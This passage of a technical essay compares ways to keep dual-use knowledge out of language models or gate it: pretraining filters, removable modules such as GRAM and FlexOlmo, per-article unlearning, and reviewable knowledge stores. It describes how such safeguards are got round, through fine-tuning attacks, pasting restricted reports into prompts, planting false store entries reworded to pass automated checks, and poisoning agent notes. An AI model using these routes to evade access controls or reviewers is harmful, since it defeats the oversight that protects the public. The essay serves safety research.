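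They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program first searched every document for a list of biological keywords and passed most documents without further checks. The stronger version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep documents that were harmless despite the keywords. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

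O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of relatively harmless biology that experts chose as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Models can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. For example, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could guess, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no clear decline.

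This result is also relevant to the worry about scattered evidence, because the filtered models were still trained on a great deal of ordinary science and could not reconstruct the answers to these questions from it. However, larger models might infer more from the same text. The filter had also removed much of the indirect evidence, because it removed many harmless documents that contained the keywords.

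O'Brien and colleagues also tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology text, for up to 10,000 steps. They report substantial resistance throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. It quickly became ineffective even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

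The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for someone who can already run a few hundred. They expect suitable training text to be harder to obtain, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. They also tested only one subject, with models that were weak by current standards.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the filtered models the missing knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract, even though they had not learned the material in training.

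This is encouraging for a store. The developer can keep a subject out of the weights and supply it through lookups, so the same core model can serve both the vetted laboratory and the member of the public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this arrangement, in which a provider could let its model use a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. The filter on the store would then control the only copy of that knowledge in the system. Their models are also much larger than the LMLMs pretrained from scratch. However, O'Brien and colleagues did not build a store or test access controls.

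The experiment shows less about whether such a model would be useful to the laboratory. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so they tested whether the model could find an answer in a short text. Interpreting a failed experiment or adapting a method takes background knowledge, and the filter may have removed some of it. The laboratory might need a model trained on more biology, which would put some of the restricted knowledge back into the weights.

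The same finding means that anyone who has a restricted report can bypass the protection by pasting it into the prompt, because the model will read it as readily as if a lookup had returned it. Permissions on the store would not prevent this, and the lookup log would not record it, as with any source outside the store. The report might come from a journal, another website, or an employee of the vetted laboratory who copied an answer. The control is therefore strongest for documents that exist in few places, and weak for published papers that the operator has moved into a restricted index.

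O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for the material could use the search tool directly. That is convincing for a fact that anyone can understand once they have found it, but less so for a technical report that a novice has but can't follow, since explaining difficult text is one of the main uses of language models. A filtered model might explain the report badly, but the multiple-choice questions didn't test that.

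Circuit breaking can close some of this gap. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when given the abstract, although no defence withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract. But a model that can't use a pasted report can't use a retrieved one either, so the safeguard would also make the restricted store useless to the laboratory. The operator could instead screen what the public uploads and exempt vetted accounts. Otherwise, the two users need models that behave differently, which requires either separate versions or a method such as GRAM that builds access control into the weights.

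## Building access control into the weights instead

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, trains one network so that each restricted subject has its own removable part. An operator could leave the virology part on for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for members of the public. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed the method at the software company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They wanted to match a set of separately filtered models, one for each kind of user, with a single training run.

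Premise 6 of the safety argument is that weights allow none of the store's controls to the same degree. GRAM and several related methods come close to refuting this for access control, at least in small models. They are much less useful to an auditor who wants to read the restricted knowledge or find out which part of it the model used.

### Training a subject into its own module

Each layer of a typical language model contains an attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. GRAM keeps a full-sized MLP as the core and adds a small one, called a module, for each restricted subject. If h is the vector that reaches this part of the layer, the output is

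E_core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where E₁ is the first module and m₁ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. To remove virology, the operator sets its m to 0 in every layer. A developer who plans to publish the weights could delete the module altogether.

Gradient routing controls which text changes which weights. In GRAM, each batch of text has a subject label. A batch of general text updates the core and the other shared weights, such as the attention mechanism. For some of these batches, the program also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the core works well with or without a module. A batch of virology papers runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the shared weights only with a set probability. The other modules stay off, so the batch doesn't change them.

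Roland and colleagues set that probability to 0.5 in their main experiment, so about half of the virology batches also changed the core. A lower setting isolates the subject better, but the core then misses the general lessons in virology papers. GRAM therefore lacks the guarantee that SILO gets from keeping documents out of training, and researchers have to measure how much virology stays in the core.

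### Measuring what is left

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio. They first train an ordinary baseline model on all the text, and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. They then fit a curve,

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Reading the curve backwards converts any loss into a number of steps. If another model has a loss of ℓ on a subject, and the baseline finished with ℓ_base, the compute ratio is

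CR = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ_base)

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 10,000. The GRAM model's compute ratio on virology is then 0.5. An operator wants a ratio near 1 on permitted subjects and a low ratio on restricted ones.

Much of a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which a model can learn elsewhere, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the virology is left. A comparison with a model that never trained on virology papers is more informative.

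### Four dual-use subjects

For their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. The specialist code was Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private codebase. They tested five permission profiles, one with no restricted subjects and four with one each.

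They compared GRAM with data filtering, which needs a separate model for each profile, and with two methods that need less computation. One of these, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a trained weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, called an adapter. The layer then uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. They trained the base model only on general text and gave each restricted subject its own adapter. The laboratory would use the base model with the virology adapter attached, and everyone else would use the base model alone.

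MaxEnt is an unlearning method. It fine-tunes a model that has already been trained on all the data, so that the model's predictions on restricted text are spread as evenly as possible.

Roland and colleagues give these average compute ratios:

| Method | General text | Permitted subjects | Restricted subjects | Restricted subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
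| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

With the relevant modules off, GRAM did almost as badly on restricted subjects as models that had never trained on them (0.543 against 0.530). The last column shows the results after the researchers acted as an attacker and fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a restricted subject. MaxEnt had looked like the best method, but it returned almost to the level of the unrestricted baseline, so the knowledge was evidently still in its weights. GRAM recovered only a little, though more than the filtered models did, perhaps because some restricted material had reached the core.

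The 512 passages contain about half a million tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues describe the attacker as limited. Some evidence about larger attacks comes from a forerunner of GRAM. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. This took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a strictly filtered model, compared with 13 million for a model that had undergone conventional unlearning.

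LoRA did slightly better than GRAM on both measures of removal, and it uses tools that developers already have. Roland and colleagues caution that the small amount of restricted text suited LoRA, whose adapters may lack the capacity for much larger amounts. In a separate test on 100-million-parameter models, they found that the training method mattered more than whether the removable part was an adapter or a small MLP.

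Scores also vary widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. With only its virology module on, GRAM scored 0.070 on Lisp, 0.650 on nuclear physics and 0.760 on cybersecurity. Leakage into the core probably explains little of the 0.760, since the LoRA model scored 0.723 with only its virology adapter attached, and neither its base nor that adapter had trained on the cybersecurity papers. More likely, both models learned much of the same material from general code and computing papers. Roland and colleagues call such capabilities entangled, and acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate them cleanly. A store doesn't solve this either, because the overlap comes from text that the developer wants the core model to learn.

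### Larger models and combined permissions

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, with virology as the only permitted subject. GRAM's ratio on the restricted subjects fell from 0.704 at 50 million parameters to 0.420 at 5 billion, and the filtered model's ratio at 5 billion was 0.419. After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio fell from 1.089 at the smallest size to 0.448 at the largest.

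The second trend is partly due to the attack, which used half a million tokens at every model size while the training data grew. That was more than a fifth of the text on each restricted subject at the smallest size, but only about 0.2% at the largest. The ratios also compare each model with a baseline of its own size. In absolute terms, larger models with their modules off still predict restricted text better than smaller ones do. The harm a model could help cause depends on what it can do, however far it lags behind an unrestricted model. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

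An operator may want to grant several permissions at once, and four modules allow 16 combinations. Although GRAM never had more than one module on during training, it scored 0.948 on virology with all four on, compared with 0.985 with the virology module alone. Its score on general text fell from 0.960 to 0.902. LoRA's scores fell further, from 0.951 to 0.780 on virology and from 0.948 to 0.761 on general text. Operators can also grant partial access by multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number increased, performance on the module's subject rose smoothly, and performance on general text was unaffected.

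### When half the labels are missing

Gradient routing needs subject labels, and nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from half of the training text and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text and trained the shared weights on it. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled batches and updated all the weights. Its ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.600, compared with 0.851 for filtering and 0.854 for LoRA.

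An effect called absorption probably explains this. Training on labelled papers makes the virology module good at predicting virology text, so it also contributes more to predictions on unlabelled virology papers and learns more of their content. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes this effect. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine the Spanish to removable weights while leaving 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed those weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

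This is GRAM's best result relative to filtering, but a fine-tuning attack reduced the advantage, raising GRAM's ratio from 0.600 to 0.760 while filtering stayed at 0.851. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in passing in an article on something else. If it misses every example of one kind, the module has no labelled examples of that kind to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for future work.

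All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the restricted models could answer virology questions or help with a practical task. They also don't know whether the separation survives instruction tuning and the other training that turns a pretrained network into an assistant. They call the research preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. Shilov and colleagues expect users could get around this kind of removal by putting the missing information in the prompt, as they can with filtered models.

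### Experts that belong to data owners

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives each module to a different data owner. It is meant for hospitals, publishers and companies that are willing to contribute to a model but can't hand over their data. It builds on the mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

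*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a second expert beside the public one in every layer, and trains only the new expert and its part of the router on the private data. Everything else stays frozen. Because every expert trains alongside the same public model, the experts work together when they are later combined, even though they never trained together.

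The router has one vector r_i for each expert and scores the expert by how well r_i matches the current token's vector x. It picks the experts with the highest scores, and the layer's output is

y = Σ softmax(r_i · x) M_i(x)

where M_i(x) is the output of expert i and the softmax turns the scores into weights. To opt out, an owner has the operator remove M_i and r_i. Nothing else in the model has trained on that owner's data, so the removal is complete by construction. GRAM can't promise this, because its core learns from restricted text some of the time. As with SILO, though, the guarantee covers documents and not facts.

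Shi and colleagues combined the public expert with seven others, trained on news, mathematics, Reddit posts and other stand-ins for private data. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. The average scores in their main results rise from 42.4 to 52.4, or about 24%, so the 41% presumably comes from a different way of averaging. Much of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5. The combined model also beat the best earlier method of merging separately trained models by about 10%. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

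Data owners who share an expert still risk having some of its training data extracted. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics data and sampled ten continuations of each. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from the mathematics expert alone, 0.7% from the combined model, and 0.1% from the public model, which had never trained on them. The public model apparently succeeded because some openings have predictable continuations. For sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

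*FlexMoRE* (2026) describes a version in which LoRA adapters can replace some of the full-sized experts, which would make each owner's contribution smaller.

### Removing a single article

GRAM and FlexOlmo restrict a whole subject or dataset at a time. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a billion-parameter model from which they could remove a single Wikipedia article. The MLP in each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. For each of about 6 million articles, a random-number generator seeded with the title picks 100 neurons from the pool. Training on an article uses the shared neurons and those 100.

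If only one article states a fact, training on other articles keeps disturbing what the shared neurons have stored about it but rarely changes that article's own neurons. The article's own neurons therefore learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that many articles state accumulate in the shared neurons.

To remove an article, the researchers ran the model with the neurons of the most similar other article instead. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the model lost most of the facts that only the removed article contained and kept those that other articles shared. It behaved much like a model retrained without the article. NPO, the unlearning method from the TOFU comparisons, damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a separate experiment on the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning undid NPO within 10 steps. With the books' neurons off,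 the new model relearned the books no faster than a model never trained on them.

This is almost as precise as a store, but it has the same difficulty with repeated facts. Many articles mention Napoleon's birthplace, so removing his biography would probably leave "Ajaccio" in the shared neurons. In the experiments, the researchers also told the model which article's neurons to use. A system that answers users' questions would have to choose the neurons itself, which would make it more like a system with lookups.

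### How a store and a module compare

| | Readable store | Modules in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit to remove | One entry | Usually a subject or a dataset, but one article in the most precise design |
| Reading the contents | A reviewer can read each entry | A reviewer can only question the model or read its training text |
| Logging use | The query and the entries returned | Which modules were on |
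| Skills as well as facts | Restricts only what its entries contain | Restricts both |
| Cost of a change | Edit an entry, with no training | Switching off is immediate, but corrections and additions usually need training |

A store's small entries make it easy to remove someone's date of birth, but they can make it laborious to restrict a whole subject such as virology, because someone has to label every relevant entry, including paraphrases. A module covers the whole subject, and absorption can make up for some missing labels. However, a module's boundaries are much harder to change, because developers must choose the subjects, owners or articles before training, whereas an operator can relabel a store entry the day after a reviewer raises a concern. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match those choices as an open problem. GRAM's modules may also have to stay fairly large,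 since Roland and colleagues tested it with at most 20, on topics in children's stories.

Each virology module in the 800-million-parameter model consists of about 49 million numbers. To find out whether a module contains a particular method, a reviewer has to question the model or search the papers the module was trained on. Ghosal and colleagues' design is no easier to inspect, because each neuron in the pool is used for about 75,000 articles.

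Modules leave a simpler log than a store does. GRAM's log would record, for example, that account 4172 had the virology module on at 14:02. An auditor could use this to check that nobody received a module without permission, but the entry would look the same whether the user asked about vaccine storage or a dangerous experiment. FlexOlmo's router makes more specific choices, but each one identifies only a dataset, not a fact, and a 500-token answer involves 64,000 of them in a model with 32 layers and four active experts.

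An active expert may not have affected the answer either. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested this on OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses eight experts at a time in each layer. In the early and middle layers tested, removing the seven highest-weighted of the eight from one layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which increases perplexity by less than 9%. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431, which increases perplexity by about 54%. A log of active experts would therefore list many that made little difference.

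An operator can test a module's effect by switching it off and running the question again, much as with an entry in a store. If the answer changes from "Ajaccio" to "Corte", the model needed the module to answer correctly. But the module contains thousands of facts, and the test doesn't show which ones mattered. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that switching off one article at a time could narrow down the source, but they leave the question of whether the results would be reliable to future work.

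Modules have their clearest advantage over a knowledge store when the thing to be controlled is a skill. Programming in Lisp, for example, takes more than the facts in a manual. GRAM's compute ratio on Lisp was 0.843 with all four modules on and 0.070 with only virology on, so switching off the Lisp module removed most of what the model had learned about predicting Lisp code. If an operator locked all of a store's Lisp manuals, a core model that had already learned the language would be unaffected. FlexOlmo's mathematics expert also adds problem-solving ability that a list of theorems would not supply.

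This could help the vetted laboratory, which may need a model with more background in biology than a filtered core provides. A virology module could supply that background and a restricted store could supply the reports, and the public would have access to neither. None of these researchers tested this combination.

The modular designs differ in how much computation they add. GRAM adds at most 10% to the MLP parameters in use when one module is on, while FlexOlmo uses 20 billion parameters for each token, compared with 7 billion for its public model. The training needed to change what a module contains is a bigger obstacle. Each FlexOlmo owner trained an expert on 50 billion tokens. A developer can add an adapter for new material later, but can't move a subject the core has already learned into a module without retraining. And if a module has wrongly learned that Napoleon was born in Corte,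 there is no entry to correct. The operator can either switch off the whole module, losing everything else in it, or train it further and then test whether the mistake has gone.

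## Reviewing what the store contains

An operator can correct a wrong entry in a store within seconds, but someone has to find it first. Premise 5 of the safety argument is that reviewers can read the contents and find what should not be there. Anyone can read the incorrect entry (Napoleon, birthplace) → Corte, but it can remain for years if nobody reads it or if the people who do think Corte sounds right.

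A store's format determines how readable it is, but how well it has been reviewed depends on how much of it people or programs have checked and what they were looking for.

### How long one reading takes

The LMLM store that Zhao and colleagues built from Wikipedia contains 54.6 million triples. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, one reading takes

54,600,000 × 10 / 3,600 ≈ 152,000 hours

or about 76 working years of 2,000 hours. The newer stores would take much longer.

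| Store | Entries | Hours for one reading | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, Wikipedia | 54.6 million | 152,000 | 76 |
| Co-LMLM, Wikipedia | 240 million | 667,000 | 333 |
| Co-LMLM, Wikipedia and web text | 2.2 billion | 6.1 million | 3,056 |

A large company could hire 76 people for a year if it thought the review was worth the money, but it would struggle to hire 3,056. Even that store covers only about 90 billion tokens of web text, whereas developers train leading models on trillions.

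Ten seconds per entry is also optimistic. That may be long enough to notice that an entry concerns a dangerous pathogen, but not to check whether the entry is true. According to *TripleGrader*, annotators usually validate automatically extracted triples by reading the source sentence and judging whether the triple represents it accurately and completely. At a minute per triple, checking the LMLM store this way would take 455 working years, and it would still miss errors in the sources themselves.

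### What a clean sample shows

The usual alternative is to read a random sample. If a fraction p of the entries are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen entries are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A reviewer who reads 3,000 entries in a little over eight hours and finds no faults can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.1%. A store of 54.6 million triples could still contain up to about 54,600 faulty entries. This bound holds only if the reviewer recognises every fault, and it doubles if the reviewer notices only half of them.

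Sampling works well for finding common errors, because if a program makes the same mistake in 5% of its entries, the sample will almost certainly include an example. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) draws on established sampling methods that give an unbiased estimate of accuracy with as little manual work as possible.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives such an estimate for a store of 38 million triples built from a language model's own knowledge. The developers judged a full evaluation infeasible, so a person checked a sample of 200 triples and found 2.0% false, and a language model with web search checked 1,000 and found 0.5% false. Those rates correspond to 760,000 and 190,000 false triples across the store. The samples are small, and four false triples out of 200 are compatible with any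 rate from roughly 0.5% to 5%. The checks showed that the method mostly works, but they didn't identify the false triples outside the samples.

Rare, deliberate faults are much harder to find this way. If someone plants 50 false entries about one medicine in the LMLM store, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the reviewer would have to read 3.2 million entries, which would take more than four years. The reviewer would then have to recognise that entry as false and search for the other 49.

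A fault rate also weights every entry equally, so a footballer's wrong birthday counts as much as a wrong dose. An operator could instead sample from the lookup log, so that reviewers mostly check the entries people use, but this would tend to miss an entry planted to answer one unusual question.

### Searching for particular faults

Reviewers who know what they are looking for can do much better than chance by searching, for example, for the names of restricted pathogens and reading only the matching entries. However, they will miss faults they haven't thought of and entries with unexpected wording. Relation names are particularly unreliable search terms, since the LMLM store has only about six triples for each distinct relation. A search for "birthplace" would miss birthplaces stored under many other relation names.

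Programs can also rank entries by how well they fit the rest of the store. *Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection in Noisy Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a test of this on triples extracted from text. The lowest-ranked triples included the false claim that Denmark is part of neurons. Annotators judged more than 85% of these triples to be errors and about 8% to be correct.

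This is an efficient way to find extraction mistakes, because they often look absurd. But someone planting a false birthplace for Napoleon would choose a plausible one, such as the Corsican town of Corte. Looking for contradictions would work better in that case, because a program can easily flag one entry that disagrees with 300 others. It may miss a planted claim about an obscure compound, though, because the store may have no other entry that contradicts it.

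Provenance records show where each entry came from. If a reviewer finds that "Corte" came from an unreliable website, they can use these records to pull up every other entry from that site. Co-LMLM's entries already link to source documents, and Zappa's proposed records would also identify the person or program that produced each claim.

Version history reduces the work of reviewing later releases. If a new release of the LMLM store changes one entry in a thousand, one person can read all 54,600 changes in about four weeks. Entries planted together may also stand out more in a list of changes than in the full store of 54.6 million. But comparing releases doesn't help reviewers find faults that were already in the first one.

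### How well automated reviewers do

Language models can read the whole store, and they often judge extracted triples about as well as people do. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) compares the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Flash and three human annotators on whether a quoted passage supported each of 1,000 triples from climate research. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 to 0.70 between Gemini and each annotator, and 0.62 to 0.69 between pairs of annotators.

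Gemini also agreed with the majority of the annotators on 97.7% of the triples, but approving every triple would have produced about 94% agreement, because the kappa of 0.798 for that comparison implies that only about 6% were unsupported. Gemini disagreed with the majority on about 23 triples, which is a lot compared with the roughly 60 unsupported ones, although some of the disagreements may have been false alarms.

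Automated reviewers can be good at finding omissions but poor at finding unsupported additions. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tested two language models as judges of text that other models had written from triples. Eleven of one model's texts left out at least one triple, and one judge caught 10 of them while the other caught 9. But 12 texts added something that the triples didn't support, and the judges flagged only one. The numbers are small, and the task was writing text from triples, not extracting triples from text. Still, the result is discouraging for stores, because a false entry is usually a plausible addition.

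Using two reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a store that kept a triple only if two models from different families approved it. The models approved 6,157 triples from the first batch and rejected 1,843. If each model independently misses 20% of errors, both will miss only 4%, but if they tend to miss the same errors, both could miss as many as 20%. The models also judged each triple in the context of a textbook, so they might well approve a mistake from the textbook.

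Another problem is that planted entries are rare, so even an accurate program can flag mostly sound ones. If the LMLM store contained 50 planted entries, a program that catches 90% of planted entries and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones would flag 45 planted entries and about 546,000 sound ones. One person would need about nine months to read them. Automated review is still clearly worth having, because reading the whole store would take 76 years.

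However, someone planting an entry could run the same program first and reword the entry until it passes. The errors in these experiments were accidental, so the results don't show how often that would work. Reading also can't catch everything, whether a person or a program does it, because some data looks harmless but still carries traits into a model trained on it.

### Who decides what enters the store

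An 8-billion-parameter Llama model extracted the 54.6 million triples in the LMLM store, and nobody approved them individually. Any fact the model got wrong or missed is therefore wrong or missing in the store. The model learned the task from GPT-4o's annotations, which Zhao and colleagues had first filtered with another copy of the Llama model. This "corrector" discarded lookups whose entity or relation was especially hard to predict.

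A reviewer who reads only the store can find errors but not omissions. The corrector removed lookups that were badly formed or that the preceding text did not support, but it also removed some for being too specific. A model trained on what is left may learn to leave similar facts unmarked, so the core model can memorise them. To find these omissions, a reviewer would have to compare the store with the original articles, which takes even longer than reading the store.

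Other facts reached neither the store nor the weights. The original LMLM pipeline cut each article off after 1,024 tokens. Feldman and colleagues found that this discarded about half of the available text. A failed lookup about someone's later life might therefore mean only that the fact appeared after the cutoff in a long article.

The format also determines what the store can hold. A birthplace fits easily into a triple, but a laboratory procedure doesn't, because its steps depend on one another. Zhao and colleagues regard extending the store beyond facts about entities as an open problem, partly because the annotating model might invent facts. In the current design, much of a procedure would remain in the running text and count toward the training loss, even though it may be what a safety reviewer most wants to find.

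Feldman and colleagues changed the extraction method for Co-LMLM. They trained two smaller models on 60,000 documents annotated by Gemini 3.1 Pro. One marks spans of text that state facts, and the other writes the question each span answers. Because the first model can only mark words that are already there, every value in the store is an exact quotation from its source. Unlike a model that writes out triples, this model can't invent a birthplace, but it can still copy a wrong one from the source.

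The model also marks too much. Feldman and colleagues' check of 25 Wikipedia articles, which found few missed facts, covered 790 annotations. About 11% of them marked something that was not a real fact or repeated an earlier annotation in the same article. If that rate held across the Wikipedia store, about 26 million of its 240 million entries would be unnecessary. Most would be harmless, but reviewers would still have to read them.

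### When models write their own entries

Some systems let models write entries as well as extract them. In *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026), a small local model answers questions from a store that larger "teacher" models write. When the store has nothing on a subject, a teacher writes a short encyclopedic section about it, which the local model can reuse for later questions. On three sets of questions, the store raised the local model's accuracy from 20–33% to 60–84%. Reusing sections cut calls to the teachers by more than half.

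Reuse also spreads mistakes. If a teacher writes that Napoleon was born in Corte, users may keep getting that answer until the section expires. The teacher sets when the section expires, which can be in minutes for a live price or in years for a stable fact such as a birthplace.

Hovagimian argues that such a store lets an auditor trace every claim to a particular section with a recorded origin. This is useful, but less so if the teacher wrote the section from its own weights. An auditor could then find out which model wrote "Corte" and when, but would have no document to check it against.

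New sections first enter a staging area. A teacher later merges overlapping sections and moves the result into the main store. In Hovagimian's tests, this made the store 31% to 33.5% smaller without reducing accuracy, so there was less to review. But a merged section can combine claims from several earlier ones, and the operator needs the old versions to see which claim came from which section. The staging area is a natural place for human review, but searches already include it, so users can receive a new section before anyone has checked it.

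AI agents that keep notes between tasks raise similar problems. An agent might summarise a web page, save the summary, and treat it as established fact a week later. Anyone who controls the page could therefore influence the store, while the version history would list the agent as the writer. Operators could limit this by recording each note's source and storing unreviewed notes separately.

The number of notes could still overwhelm reviewers. If 1,000 agents each saved 100 notes a day, spending ten seconds on each note would take about 35 full-time reviewers.

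### Stores of learned vectors

The entries discussed so far contain words, but in other designs the model looks up vectors it learned in training. Memory layers, for example, compare the network's internal state with a large table of learned keys and return the matching vectors. DeepSeek's Engram instead uses the input text to look up its vectors. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this approach conditional memory in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*.

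Suppose the text so far ends with "Napoleon Bonaparte". Engram takes the last two tokens, and separately the last three, and ignores differences such as capital letters. A fixed formula called a hash turns each short sequence into a row number. Several hashes point to rows in different tables, and the program joins the vectors in those rows into one vector, e. The network then decides how much of it to use:

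α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

Here h is the network's internal state, W_K is a learned matrix, d is the number of entries in each vector, and norm puts the vectors on a common scale. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The network converts e into an update, multiplies it by α, and adds the product to h. If the retrieved vector doesn't suit the context, α should be close to 0.

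An operator can log these lookups, but the row numbers depend only on the last few tokens, so anyone with the text could calculate them. Recording α would show how strongly the network used each lookup, but not what information the network got from it.

Different phrases also share rows. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with 196 billion Engram parameters, reports about 16 million rows per table. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences, or about 600 per row, although most of them never occur in practice. Using several tables helps the network tell phrases apart, but an operator who erased the rows for "Napoleon Bonaparte" would also damage the information stored for other phrases that share those rows.

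*EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that stores a separate correction vector for each edited phrase and leaves the original tables unchanged. A reviewer could read the list of edited phrases, but not the corrections or the original contents. The old information also remains in the tables, so the method is poorly suited to deletion requests.

In Drexler's worst plausible case, readers would understand little of an entry's content but could still tell its general topic, for example that it concerned stars and not molecules. Engram is harder to read because a single row may serve many unrelated phrases and so have no recognisable topic.

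It is also unclear how much factual knowledge the tables hold. When Cheng and colleagues added Engram to a 27-billion-parameter model, its score rose by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but by 5.0 on BBH, a test of reasoning. They explain that the early layers no longer need to piece together familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for harder work.

In some models, the store's contents seem to matter very little. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) reports that an image generator trained with a table of fixed random numbers did almost as well as one with a learned table. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes a similar memory that changed the network's internal state by less than 0.85% after training. The developers removed it before release. The number of lookups in such a table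 is therefore a poor measure of what a model knows.

### Whether performance favours unreadable stores

Developers have good reasons to use learned vectors. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory instead of on more expensive graphics processors, which slowed the model by less than 3%. Besides DeepSeek's model, *NGM* (2026) lists LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models that use related lookups. But Engram seems mostly to serve a different purpose from a database of facts, so its success doesn't show that readable facts perform worse than learned vectors.

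Co-LMLM provides a more direct test because it also has a version that writes each query as an ordinary question. Both versions have 360 million parameters and were trained on the same annotated text.

| | Vector queries | Written questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.9 | 15.4 |
| PopQA | 50.6 | 43.2 |
| SimpleQA | 21.7 | 7.5 |
| Time to form a query | 2.2 ms | 28.6 ms |

Readable queries were slower and much less accurate. Some of the difference may come from the search method, since a separate, small network turned the readable queries into vectors. Feldman and colleagues also point out that the model's internal state can draw on the whole context, unlike a short query.

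An auditor loses that extra context. Asked who wrote *Rage*, Co-LMLM retrieved "Bob Woodward", but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books have that title. A written question might have shown which one the model was looking up, but a log containing only a vector and "Bob Woodward" doesn't.

The case for unreadable entries is much weaker. Co-LMLM achieved its scores with values in plain text, and only its queries and keys were vectors. Searches with readable queries can also compete with vector searches on some tests. An ordinary model of the same size, given Wikipedia passages found by BM25, scored 42.5 on TriviaQA, above Co-LMLM's 36.9, but only 33.9 on PopQA. These results all come from small models, and larger commercial systems could give different results.

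An operator might be able to make Co-LMLM's logged queries partly readable without changing how the model searches. Training moves each query vector closer to the vector for the question that its fact answers. If the operator kept those questions, such as "Where was Napoleon born?", a program could show an auditor the one closest to each logged query. Feldman and colleagues did not test this. About 24% of the annotations they checked had a fault in the span, question or answer, so some of the questions shown would be misleading. They would also leave out any other context in the query vector.

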